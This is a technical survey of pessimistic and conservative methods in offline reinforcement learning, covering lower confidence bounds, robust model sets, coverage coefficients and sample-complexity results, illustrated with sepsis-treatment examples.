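# Pessimism under model uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning and Bayesian agents

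## Acting on a world model that may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, repeatedly takes an action, receives a numerical score called a reward, and ends up in a new situation. Its task is to get the highest total reward it can. Many agents use a learned world model, a hypothesis fitted to past data that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any action. The agent can use this model to compare plans before carrying any of them out. But learned models contain errors, and a search for the best plan tends to select one whose reward the model overestimates.

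Pessimism, sometimes called conservatism, is a family of remedies for this problem. A pessimistic agent ranks its plans by a low estimate of their value. Researchers have developed the idea most fully for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data by trying actions. It also appears in safe reinforcement learning and in the theory of Bayesian agents, which spread their belief over many world models.

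### A treatment policy from hospital records

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common test case. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses as the patient responds. Much of the research uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays. According to *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), its records include vital signs, laboratory tests, medication, fluid intake and output, and scores of disease severity. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) compared policies for fluids and vasopressors using MIMIC-III data from diagnosis to 48 hours after onset.

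The basic terms fit this example directly. The state s is what the records show about a patient at one moment. The action a is a choice of doses. The reward r might be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. A policy π is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

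V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s and following π.

The companion quantity Q^π(s,a) is the value of taking action a first and following π afterwards. The choice of γ strongly affects how much later rewards count. The 2026 sepsis study used γ = 0.7 to emphasize immediate and short-term effects, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than 3 percent of its undiscounted value. At γ = 0.99, the same reward would count for 90 percent.

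The policy that produced the dataset, here the doctors' habits, is called the behaviour policy, π_b. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which someone collects the data once, under a behaviour policy that may be unknown, and the learned policy is deployed only after training ends. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) notes a further limit of hospital records, which is that they contain outcomes only for the treatments patients received.

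### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even in a single decision, someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose that three treatments are all worth exactly 0, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so the chosen treatment will look 0.85 better than it is. With thirty treatments the gap is about 2. A search for the best treatment policy for a 48-hour course compares an enormous number of candidates, so it has many more chances to pick one whose value is overestimated.

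Sequences of decisions make matters worse. Q-learning, a standard method, fits its estimate of Q(s,a) to the target

r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum selects the optimistic error, and the update then carries that error back to earlier states. A small calculation gives the scale. Let every reward be 0, let three actions be open in every state, and let each estimate carry a lasting independent error of standard deviation 1. The inflation then settles at 0.85γ/(1−γ), which is about 2 for γ = 0.7 and about 84 for γ = 0.99.

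An agent that can act in the world corrects much of this error by trying the overrated action, collecting a poor reward and lowering its estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction, and *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a permanent overestimation of poor actions. The errors are also largest where the learned policy departs from the doctors' practice. Under this mismatch, called distribution shift, the learned policy reaches states and actions in different proportions from π_b, and the estimates there rest on few observations or none. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the larger errors to these unfamiliar actions. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (2022) notes that in the sepsis data the problem affects patients with high severity scores, for whom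 a wrong dose can do the most harm.

Standard remedies from online learning reduce the overestimation only slightly, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025). These remedies include using vast amounts of data and double Q-learning, in which one estimate is used to choose the action and another to evaluate it.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined treatment policies learned from a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Over about 450 runs, the study compared two ways of estimating how much a policy would improve on practice. Estimates read from the same Q-function that chose the actions were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q evaluation, which fits a fresh value function to the finished policy. Even the lower estimates do not establish a benefit, because they may reflect confounding, which the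 study goes on to examine. Doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is, so a treatment can look good because healthier patients received it. Pessimism about small samples does not correct for this, because a margin based on the number of records shrinks as records accumulate, while the confounding remains.

### Model uncertainty and randomness

A treatment's outcome can be unpredictable because of randomness in the world or because of model uncertainty. Suppose 10,000 patients received a standard dose and 6,000 survived, while four received an unusually high dose and three survived. We know the survival rate for the standard dose to within about a percentage point, but we can't say whether the next patient will live, and more records would not reduce this randomness. The survival rate for the high dose might be 90 percent or 30 percent, and data from more patients would resolve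 this model uncertainty.

The literature has several names for these two kinds of uncertainty. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call them inherent uncertainty and parameter uncertainty. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, follows decision analysts in using "uncertainty" for randomness with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities, whereas most machine-learning authors use "uncertainty" in the opposite sense. The distinction matters in practice because an agent can be indifferent to risk, caring only about average survival, and still have reason to be pessimistic about the dose that only four patients received.

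### Three forms of pessimism

**Subtracting a margin.** The agent replaces each estimate with a lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the estimate minus a margin chosen so that the true value lies above the bound with high probability. For outcomes between 0 and 1, a textbook margin at 95 percent confidence is √(ln 20 / (2n)), where n is the number of patients. The margin is 0.01 for the standard dose and 0.61 for the high dose, which gives lower bounds of 0.59 and 0.14. The agent therefore stays with the standard dose, even though the high dose has the higher raw estimate.

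The agent can plan in its learned model with a penalised reward, r(s,a) − λu(s,a), where u measures the model's uncertainty about state s and action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Often, u is computed from an ensemble of models trained on the same data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the effect as favouring decisions on which the models are consistent.

**Taking the worst case over a set of models.** The agent keeps a set M of plausible world models, values each policy by the model in M that is least kind to it, and picks the policy for which this figure is highest:

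max over π of ( min over ν in M of V_ν^π ),

where V_ν^π is the value of π if ν is the true model.

Many offline algorithms also keep the learned policy close to the behavior policy π_b. This limits which actions the policy takes without making any estimate pessimistic. In the extreme case, pure imitation, the algorithm doesn't use outcomes at all.

The three forms are closely related, and under some conditions they coincide. A penalty always amounts to a margin. Because expected rewards add up, the penalised value of a policy equals its ordinary value in the model minus λ times the discounted uncertainty the policy is expected to encounter. The result is a true lower confidence bound only if λu is large enough to cover the model's real error. Ensemble disagreement doesn't guarantee this, since models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

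If the set M contains the true model with high probability, a policy's worst-case value over M is a lower confidence bound on its true value, and the bound holds for all policies simultaneously. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* derives such a set, called a confidence region, from a history of observations and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over it.

The link between worst case and penalty takes a little algebra. Suppose that M lets the probabilities of the next state vary separately for each state and action, within a set P(s,a) around the estimate p̂. Iyengar proved that planning can then proceed step by step. With discounting, and with the reward known, the equation is

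V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · min over p in P(s,a) of E_p[V(s′)] }.

Adding and subtracting γE_p̂[V(s′)] turns this into ordinary planning with p̂ and a penalty of

γ ( E_p̂[V(s′)] − min over p in P(s,a) of E_p[V(s′)] ).

Planning for the worst case therefore amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward, and the penalty depends on the value function V. It is large where the model is uncertain and the possible next states differ greatly in value, and it is zero where they all have the same value. A penalty computed beforehand from ensemble disagreement cannot account for these differences in value.

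Iyengar calls the separate variation "rectangularity", and it can overstate the danger. If a patient is allergic to exactly one of two drugs and a policy gives both in turn, every coherent model predicts one bad reaction. A rectangular set also includes the case where both drugs do harm, because the adversary's choice at one step does not limit its choice at the next. Iyengar concedes that rectangularity is not always appropriate. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, accept the assumption because the problem with one fixed unknown model seems hard to solve. The version in which the model may change at every step can be solved with a variant of ordinary dynamic programming, and it gives a conservative bound for the fixed-model problem.

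### Optimism and averaging

An optimistic agent instead values each policy by the most favourable plausible model, so the min in the formula becomes a max. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, took the idea for their pessimistic agent from an optimistic agent of this kind. They write that optimism is meant to encourage exploration and pessimism to discourage novelty. Optimism makes sense for an agent that can keep learning, because an untried action is either as good as hoped or the agent finds out that it is not. This reasoning fails if the action leads into a trap, a situation from which no later action can recover the lost value. It also fails offline, where the agent never learns whether the action was as good as it hoped.

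The other alternative is to average over world models. A Bayesian agent gives each model a posterior, its probability after the data, and can rank policies by their value averaged over the posterior. A Bayes-adaptive policy also takes into account what it will learn from its actions, as when a doctor gives a small test dose first. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment to correct the optimizer's curse, because if each estimate is already the average value given everything known, the option with the highest estimate won't fall short of it on average.

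That holds only if the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, is right. The example of the two doses shows how much the prior can matter. In the table, the uniform prior treats all survival rates as equally likely, and the sceptical prior is equivalent to having already seen ten patients, five of whom survived.

| Rule | Standard dose | High dose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 0.60 | 0.75 | high |
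| Lower confidence bound | 0.59 | 0.14 | standard |
| Upper confidence bound (optimism) | 0.61 | 1.00 | high |
| Posterior average, uniform prior | 0.60 | 0.67 | high |
| Posterior average, sceptical prior | 0.60 | 0.57 | standard |

Nilim and El Ghaoui object to the Bayesian approach because it requires perfect knowledge of the whole prior. A defender of averaging can answer that the worst-case approach also involves an arbitrary choice, which is where to draw the boundary of the set of models. If a model in which the high dose is lethal has a probability of 1 percent, it slightly lowers the average value of that dose. In a worst-case calculation, the same model determines the result if it falls inside the set and has no effect if it falls outside.

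### Worst cases before 2015

Early work in reinforcement learning guarded against unlucky outcomes rather than errors in the model. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that expected value can be a misleading criterion and proposed judging a policy by its worst possible outcome. García and Fernández reproduce his example, in which one policy earns 311 + 2γ on average but only 44 + 2γ in the worst case, and another always earns 310 + 2γ. Expected value favours the first policy by only one point. Heger's learning rule, Q̂-learning, replaces the estimate for an action with r + γ max Q̂(s′,a′) whenever that value is lower than the current estimate. Estimates never rise, so one bad outcome permanently lowers an action's estimate, however rare that outcome is.

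In 2003, Chris Gaskett tested Heger's rule in a simulated world with a cliff and random movement. García and Fernández report that he found its extreme pessimism "more injurious than beneficial". His compromise scored the next state by a weighted mix of its best and worst actions. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as under Heger's rule, but it did reach the goal in some cases. Heger had proposed a milder criterion in 1994, which ignores returns whose probability is below a chosen level.

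Operations researchers approached the problem through model uncertainty. J. K. Satia and R. L. Lave studied decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, but Iyengar complains that they and their successors did not discuss where the set of models should come from. Iyengar derives the set from data, as a confidence region whose level the designer can choose, and so do Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. This approach requires only modest extra computation.

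The weak point of the robust approach is the data it needs. In their shorter paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui obtain their likelihood sets from a controlled experiment that starts from every state and counts the transitions. Cohen and Hutter object that no one can know all the transition probabilities, even approximately, unless someone has observed every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. For example, bounding the chance that a fivefold dose stops the heart requires data from patients who received that dose.

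One approach is to widen the set of plausible models where data are scarce, until an untried action could lead to any state. An agent that plans for the worst case will then avoid that action, even if no one has seen it fail. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues took a similar approach in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which considers deterministic environments where similar situations have similar consequences. They sought the sequence of actions with the best worst-case return over all dynamics and rewards compatible with a fixed sample of trajectories. Later offline methods follow the same principle. It still requires a list of possible states, so the agent can't account for a failure that no one thought to list. Cohen and Hutter's agent, which can hand a decision to a trusted mentor, is an attempt to do without such a list.

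### Proofs and experiments

Some of the evidence on pessimism comes from proofs, which bound how much value an agent can lose under given assumptions about the world and the data. The loss for a policy learned from a fixed dataset is its suboptimality, the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. If the agent keeps acting, the loss is its regret, the total shortfall over time against a stated comparison such as the best policy or a mentor. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that regret suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable, but that a policy learned from hospital records needs a guarantee, with a stated confidence level, that it improves on current practice. Such offline guarantees depend on coverage, measured by C*, the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears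 in the dataset. Expert data have a C* of 1. If the best treatment never occurs in the records, C* is infinite, and no number of such records ensures improvement without further assumptions.

Experiments mostly use neural networks, for which these assumptions are hard to check, and simulated tasks, where researchers can run the learned policy and measure its reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that theory in the field often trails empirical success by years, and that the benchmarks are simplified versions of the settings where people would use the methods. Sepsis research has the same limitation. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* tested its policies on simulated patients, starting from the recorded initial states of real patients.

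## Proofs for fixed datasets: choosing by the lower confidence bound

### Two arms

A bandit is a one-step decision problem in which the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. In the offline version, the agent has only a record of earlier pulls and their rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the record contains 1,000 pulls of arm A with a mean reward of 0.60 and 4 pulls of arm B with a mean of 0.75.

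Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent rewards can stray from the true mean. The probability that the average is too high by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives √(ln 20 / (2n)), the margin used for the two doses, so the lower confidence bounds are

arm A: 0.60 − √(2.996 / 2,000) = 0.60 − 0.039 = 0.561

arm B: 0.75 − √(2.996 / 8) = 0.75 − 0.612 = 0.138.

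An agent that chooses by average picks B, while one that chooses by lower bound picks A. The second agent would switch to B if B kept its average of 0.75 over 44 pulls, because B's lower bound would then rise to 0.565.

Each of these bounds can fail 5 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 10 percent. The proof requires all of them to hold at once. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, therefore use the wider margin √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)), where K is the number of arms and δ is the probability of failure they accept. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the lower bounds become 0.55 and 0.01, and the choice is the same. Because K is inside a logarithm, going from two arms to a thousand widens each margin by only 56 percent. An arm that nobody has pulled gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1.

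The same paper shows how badly choosing the arm with the highest average reward can do. In its example, the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other arm gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If the dataset contains a single pull of some inferior arm, that pull may well have given 1, and the arm then has the highest average. The paper proves that for any number of records N from 500 upwards, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies at least 90 percent of the data and this rule still has an expected loss of just under 0.3. On the same problems, the loss of the LCB rule shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

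### Why only the best policy needs data

The reason the rule works takes three lines of algebra, and it holds for policies of any length as well as for single arms. The derivation here follows Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy, V̂(π) for the estimate, π* for the best policy and π̂ for the policy with the highest estimate. Adding and subtracting the two estimates splits the suboptimality into three parts:

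V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate of all. The last bracket is the amount by which the agent overrates the policy it chose. If the estimates never exceed the truth, this bracket is not positive either, and what remains is

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V̂(π*).

So the loss is at most the estimation error on the best policy. With ordinary estimates, the optimizer's curse increases the loss through the last bracket. The agent selects π̂ partly because its estimate is too high, and since nobody knows beforehand which policy that will be, the only general protection is accurate estimates for every policy the agent might choose. Earlier theory therefore required data on all policies. Pessimism removes this requirement because a policy with little data gets a low estimate and can't be selected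 because of a lucky overestimate. For example, a hospital can reject reckless doses without having records of them.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a review of the theory, describes the result as a guarantee whose error depends only on how much the method underestimates the value of the optimal policy, π*. The proof doesn't require π* to be optimal, so the same argument works for any policy. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as every policy whose value can be estimated accurately from the data. If the best treatment is missing from the records but a good one is common, the learned policy is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the good one.

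The inequality also shows why the margin should be no wider than validity requires. When rewards are positive, an estimate of zero for every policy is a valid lower bound, but it is useless because the right-hand side is then the whole value of the best policy. Validity is a strong requirement, since the lower bounds must hold for all policies simultaneously, including whichever one the search selects.

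In the two-armed example, the agent picks A because A has the higher lower confidence bound, which doesn't show that B is worse. If B is truly the better arm, the loss is at most B's true mean minus 0.138, a bound that could be as large as 0.86.

### Pessimism over many steps

In a longer problem an error at one step distorts the estimates for all the steps before it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, dealt with this by subtracting a penalty at every step. They consider a process with a fixed number H of decisions, a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and no discounting. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts from the last decision and works backwards. At decision h it computes

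Q̂_h(s,a) = (estimated reward + estimated mean of V̂_{h+1}(s′)) − Γ_h(s,a),

where Γ_h(s,a) is the penalty. It cuts off any result below zero or above the largest total reward still available, picks the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state, and records that figure as V̂_h(s) for use one step earlier.

The theorem needs one property of the penalty. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimate in brackets must lie within Γ_h(s,a) of the figure that the true reward and transition probabilities would give, for every state, action and step. Let ι_h(s,a) be that true figure minus Q̂_h(s,a). If the bracket is too high by as much as Γ, subtracting Γ brings it back to the truth, so ι is never negative. If the bracket is too low by Γ, the subtraction doubles the shortfall, so ι is never more than 2Γ. Jin and colleagues show that the suboptimality equals the sum of ι along the path of the best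 policy, minus the sum of ι along the path of the learned policy, plus a term that is zero or negative when the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Dropping everything that can't be positive leaves

suboptimality ≤ 2 · Σ_h E_π*[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ].

The expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy would visit in the real world. If there are ten decisions and Γ is 0.02 at each one, the loss is at most 0.4 out of a possible 10. A state and action with Γ = 1 that the best policy reaches one time in ten would add 0.2 to this bound. A state and action that the best policy never reaches would add nothing, even if the dataset has little data on it.

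Jin and colleagues call the sum of errors along the learned policy's path "spurious correlation", because the policy and the errors come from the same data. If the two were independent, unbiased errors would average out. They call the sum along the best policy's path "intrinsic uncertainty" and prove that no algorithm can eliminate it.

For problems with a modest number of states the penalty can be a multiple of H/√n, where n counts the visits to that state and action. For larger problems they assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of d features φ(s,a), and use

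Γ(s,a) = κ · √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ), with Λ = Σ φφᵀ + I,

where the sum runs over the records for that step, I is the identity matrix and κ grows as dH, up to a logarithm. The square root is small when the dataset has many records with similar features, even if this exact state and action never occurs. The lower bound in the same paper covers this linear case. For any algorithm there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected loss is at least a constant multiple of the summed square roots along the best policy's path. The two results therefore match except for κ. Splitting the data, so that each step's regression uses records that played no part in estimating the later values, cuts the factor d in κ to √d.

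As Jin and colleagues say, their guarantee assumes nothing about coverage, but the bound it gives still depends on coverage. If the dataset misses the best policy's path, Γ is large there and the bound is uninformative. The theorem requires only that the dataset "comply" with the decision process, meaning that each recorded reward and next state follows the true probabilities given the recorded state and action. The people collecting the data may choose actions in any way, even adversarially. Confounding in medical records can break compliance, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

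### Coverage and the rates it gives

To turn such bounds into a number of records, Rashidinejad and colleagues summarise the dataset by a single figure. Let d*(s,a) be the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on state s and action a, and μ(s,a) the probability that a record in the dataset shows that pair. Coverage is

C* = max over s, a of d*(s,a) / μ(s,a).

In a bandit, C* is 1/μ(a*), where a* is the best arm. If the shares in the two-armed example match the underlying probabilities, C* is 1.004 when A is the best arm and 251 when B is.

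The rate for bandits follows almost at once. The best arm has about N/C* records, and with high probability at least half that many. Its lower bound falls short of the truth by at most twice the margin, which gives

suboptimality ≤ 2 √( C* ln(2K/δ) / N )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided N is at least 8C* ln(1/δ). For the example with A as the best arm and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.13. With B as the best arm the formula exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

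Rashidinejad and colleagues extend the analysis to contextual bandits, where the agent sees a state before choosing but its choice doesn't affect the next state, and then to full decision processes. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and S is the number of states.

| Problem | Loss of the LCB rule, at most | Loss no algorithm can avoid in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
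| Bandit, 1 < C* < 2 | √(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| Contextual bandit, S ≥ 2 | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N |
| Decision process | √(SC*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |

In the setting of the second row, choosing the most-played arm, a simple form of imitation, beats pessimism when C* is below 2. The best arm then accounts for more than half of the expected records, so an agent can find it by counting pulls and ignoring the rewards. The expected loss of this rule is at most (C*²/(4(C*−1))) to the power −N/2. For C* = 1.5 and 100 records, this bound is about 0.003, while √(C*/N) is 0.12.

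An agent can exploit this only if it knows that C* is below 2, because choosing the most-played arm fails completely above that point. Rashidinejad and colleagues asked whether any single choice of margin would give the LCB rule the best rate both above and below 2. A very wide margin turns it into the most-played-arm rule, and a margin of zero turns it into the highest-average rule. They prove that no margin between these extremes achieves the best rate in both ranges.

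With two or more states, the advantage of counting disappears. If C* = 1.2, for example, the dataset can contain slightly more records of the wrong action than of the right one for a fifth of patients, while the doctors are always right about the other four fifths. The most-played action is then wrong for that fifth no matter how many records accumulate, and the loss can stay at 0.2 or more. The LCB rule uses the rewards, so it can learn the right action for these patients as records accumulate. It also achieves the best possible rate for every C* without needing C* as an input. On expert data its loss falls as S/N, as fast as imitation, and as C* rises the rate slows towards 1/√N.

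The central inequality alone would give only 1/√N, so this result needs a finer argument. In states where the best action is more than ten times as common as all the others together, its penalty is so much smaller than theirs that the LCB rule picks it almost regardless of the estimated rewards. The remaining states have a total weight of order C* − 1, which is the source of that factor in the table. The S/N term accounts for states in which the best action never appears in the data.

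For decision processes, the upper and lower bounds in the table differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ)² under the square root, so the corresponding numbers of records differ by the same factor. This factor is about 11 at γ = 0.7 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Rashidinejad and colleagues expected a better penalty to remove the gap.

C* can be enormous in long problems. If doctors give the best of five doses one time in five at each of twelve decisions, and the final state records the whole course of treatment, the best course appears once in 5¹² cases and C* is about 244 million. However, C* may stay close to 5 if patients' states soon stop depending on earlier doses. The amount of data pessimism requires therefore depends heavily on how the designer describes the state.

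### The worst case over a set of models

The LCB rule attaches a penalty to each state and action. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, work with whole world models instead. Their algorithm, Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization, begins with a class F of candidate models and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the candidate that gives the recorded transitions the highest likelihood.
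2. Keep every candidate whose average log-likelihood on the n records is within a constant times ln(|F|/δ)/n of the best, where |F| is the number of candidates. Call this set M.
3. Choose the policy π that maximises the smallest value V_ν^π over the models ν in M.

The threshold in step 2 is wide enough that the true model survives with probability 1 − δ, provided that it was in F to begin with. In that case the smallest value over M never exceeds the true value, and the central inequality applies unchanged. It remains to bound how much the worst surviving model underrates a comparison policy π. Every model in M predicts nearly as well as the truth on the data. Uehara and Sun define a coefficient C†_π, the largest factor by which a candidate's mean squared prediction error can grow when one moves from the dataset's states and actions to those that π visits. Their guarantee is

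V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ c (1−γ)⁻² √( C†_π ln(|F|/δ) / n )

for some constant c, and it holds for all policies π simultaneously. Those include policies whose choice depends on the whole history, which matters when the best policy is missing from the data and the strongest covered one happens to use past observations.

The coefficient C†_π is never larger than the ratio of visits used in C*, and it can be much smaller. If every candidate model makes the effect of a dose linear, records of low and medium doses determine the effect of a high dose that no patient received. The ratio of visits is then infinite, but C†_π is finite. This extrapolation depends entirely on the assumption that the true model is in F. If the real effect turns down at high doses and no candidate model includes this, all the models in M can make the same wrong prediction, and taking the worst of them does not protect against the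 error.

This generality also increases the amount of data required. For a table of S states and A actions, Uehara and Sun's bound requires a number of records that grows as S²A·C*/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for a loss of ε. The best known rate for tables is smaller by a factor of SA/(1−γ), which is 50,000 for 100 states, five actions and γ = 0.99. The max-min problem in step 3 is also hard to solve. As an alternative, Uehara and Sun propose sampling models from a posterior and improving the policy a little in each, without explicit pessimism, but the guarantee for this method holds only on average over the prior.

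The shape of the plausible set also affects the result. Li, Ma and Srebro studied contextual bandits whose rewards are linear in d features, and compared confidence sets shaped like balls, boxes and forms in between. In suitably scaled coordinates, a box lets each coordinate of the unknown parameter vary separately within its own interval. Their ball must be √d times as wide to contain the true parameter with the same confidence, and it then encloses the entire box. The box therefore gives the least pessimistic worst case, even though letting errors vary separately can exaggerate the danger when a model's errors are linked. Li, Ma and Srebro prove that the box's guarantee is at least as good as that of every other shape in the family, up to logarithmic factors. In a plain table, the box gives exactly the LCB rule.

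### Closing the gap in the rates

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed the excess factor of 1/(1−γ)² for decision processes with finitely many states and actions. They prove that pessimistic value iteration in the learned model finds a policy within ε of the best from

N ≈ S·C* / ((1−γ)³ε²)

records, up to constants and logarithms, and that no algorithm can do with fewer in the worst case.

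One of the two excess factors of 1/(1−γ) came from the penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues used a Hoeffding margin, which treats the value of the next state as if it might swing over the full range from 0 to 1/(1−γ). Li, Shi and colleagues use a Bernstein margin, roughly

√( Var(V̂(s′)) · L / n ) + L / ((1−γ)n),

where the variance is over the next states that the learned model predicts and L is a logarithmic factor. When all likely next states are about equally good, the first term almost vanishes. The other factor came from splitting the data. The earlier proof divided the records into roughly 1/(1−γ) separate batches, one for each round of value iteration, in order to keep the estimates independent. Li, Shi and colleagues use all the records in every round and handle the dependence in the analysis, by comparing the learned model with versions from which they have left out part of the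 data.

Other methods had already reached the exponent 3, but only after a very large initial sample. Li, Shi and colleagues cite a variance-reduced form of pessimistic Q-learning whose rate is optimal only when the loss ε is at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, this means a loss of at most 0.01, when the total value can be as high as 100. The new guarantee covers every level of accuracy and uses a slightly smaller measure of coverage, which caps d*(s,a) at 1/S. A state that the best policy visits constantly therefore does not need a matching share of the data.

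A world model with S states and A actions contains about S²A transition probabilities, but the required number of records can be far smaller. The learned model may then be wrong almost everywhere, but the policy is still close to the best because errors matter only along the best policy's path.

Two papers treat the question as settled for tabular problems. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Li, Shi and colleagues with the first characterisation over the full range of accuracy, and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls the optimal rate for model-based methods "now settled" in its survey of earlier work. The second paper also studies datasets that score only whole trajectories, such as hospital records that show whether a patient survived but give no reward for each dose. It finds that learning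 may become statistically intractable when the objective is a nonlinear function of the whole trajectory. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) applies the same pessimistic approach to an agent that is averse to variable rewards. The existing proofs do not apply directly to this agent because they rely on the value being a plain expected sum.

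Knowing the worst-case rate gives little indication of how many records a given problem needs. Li, Shi and colleagues give explicit constants that are sufficient for their theorem, though they call them conservative, and the leading one is about 3 million. With 100 states, expert data, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the theorem requires more than 300 billion records, even before multiplying by the logarithmic factor. In the contextual-bandit proof of Rashidinejad and colleagues, with 100 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty for a state and action exceeds the largest possible reward until that pair has nearly 20,000 records. Anyone who applies the method has to choose a smaller penalty, and the proof then no longer guarantees the result.

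Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, tried to explain why practice is often better than the worst case. For problems with H decisions and n recorded episodes, their main term is

Σ over steps, states and actions of d*(s,a) · √( Var(r + V*(s′)) / (n·μ(s,a)) ),

where V* is the value of the best policy from the next state onwards, and d* and μ are now probabilities at a single step. Here each pair contributes according to its own coverage and its own randomness, whereas C* judges the whole dataset by its worst pair. If the world is deterministic the main term is zero, and the loss falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The guarantee begins only when n is large compared with one over the smallest positive probability in the data, so rare state-action pairs can delay it for a long time, including pairs that the best policy never visits.

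### What happens without coverage

Every guarantee here depends on data about the policy that serves as the comparison, though the authors express the requirement differently.

| Result | What the dataset must cover | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | nothing in advance, but the bound grows where the best policy's path is thinly covered | records comply with the decision process; Γ is a valid margin |
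| Rashidinejad and colleagues | every pair the best policy visits, with finite C* | finitely many states and actions; independent records |
| Uehara and Sun | the comparison policy, with finite C†_π | the true model is among the candidates |
| Li, Shi and colleagues | every pair the best policy visits, with finite C* | finitely many states and actions; independent records; known rewards |
| Yin and Wang | every pair that some best policy visits, or else the loss has a constant part | finitely many states and actions |

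No algorithm could drop the requirement. Suppose all the records show one treatment, which succeeds half the time, and a second treatment has never been tried. In one possible world the second treatment always succeeds, and in another it always fails. Both worlds produce the same records. An agent that gives the second treatment with probability p loses (1−p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second, so it loses at least 1/4 in one of them, however many records of the first treatment it has.

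The pessimist sets p = 0. This guarantees doing as well as current practice, but loses 1/2 if the untried treatment is the good one. Tossing a coin would limit the loss to 1/4 in both worlds, but would do worse than current practice in one of them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* makes the same distinction with an example in which the policy with the best guaranteed return differs from the one with the smallest guaranteed regret. Pessimism as defined here maximises the guaranteed return.

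Yin and Wang bound the loss that missing actions cause in longer problems. Their extreme example is a clumsy doctor who always uses one treatment, which leaves a constant loss however many episodes are recorded. For the bound, they construct an artificial process in which any action missing from the data leads to a state with no further reward. More data of the same kind shrinks the other terms in the bound but not the constant one, which is the expected number of decisions the best policy would make at or after such a gap. If there are twelve decisions and the best policy has a 30 percent chance of leaving the data at the ninth, the last four are lost with that probability, so the constant is 1.2.

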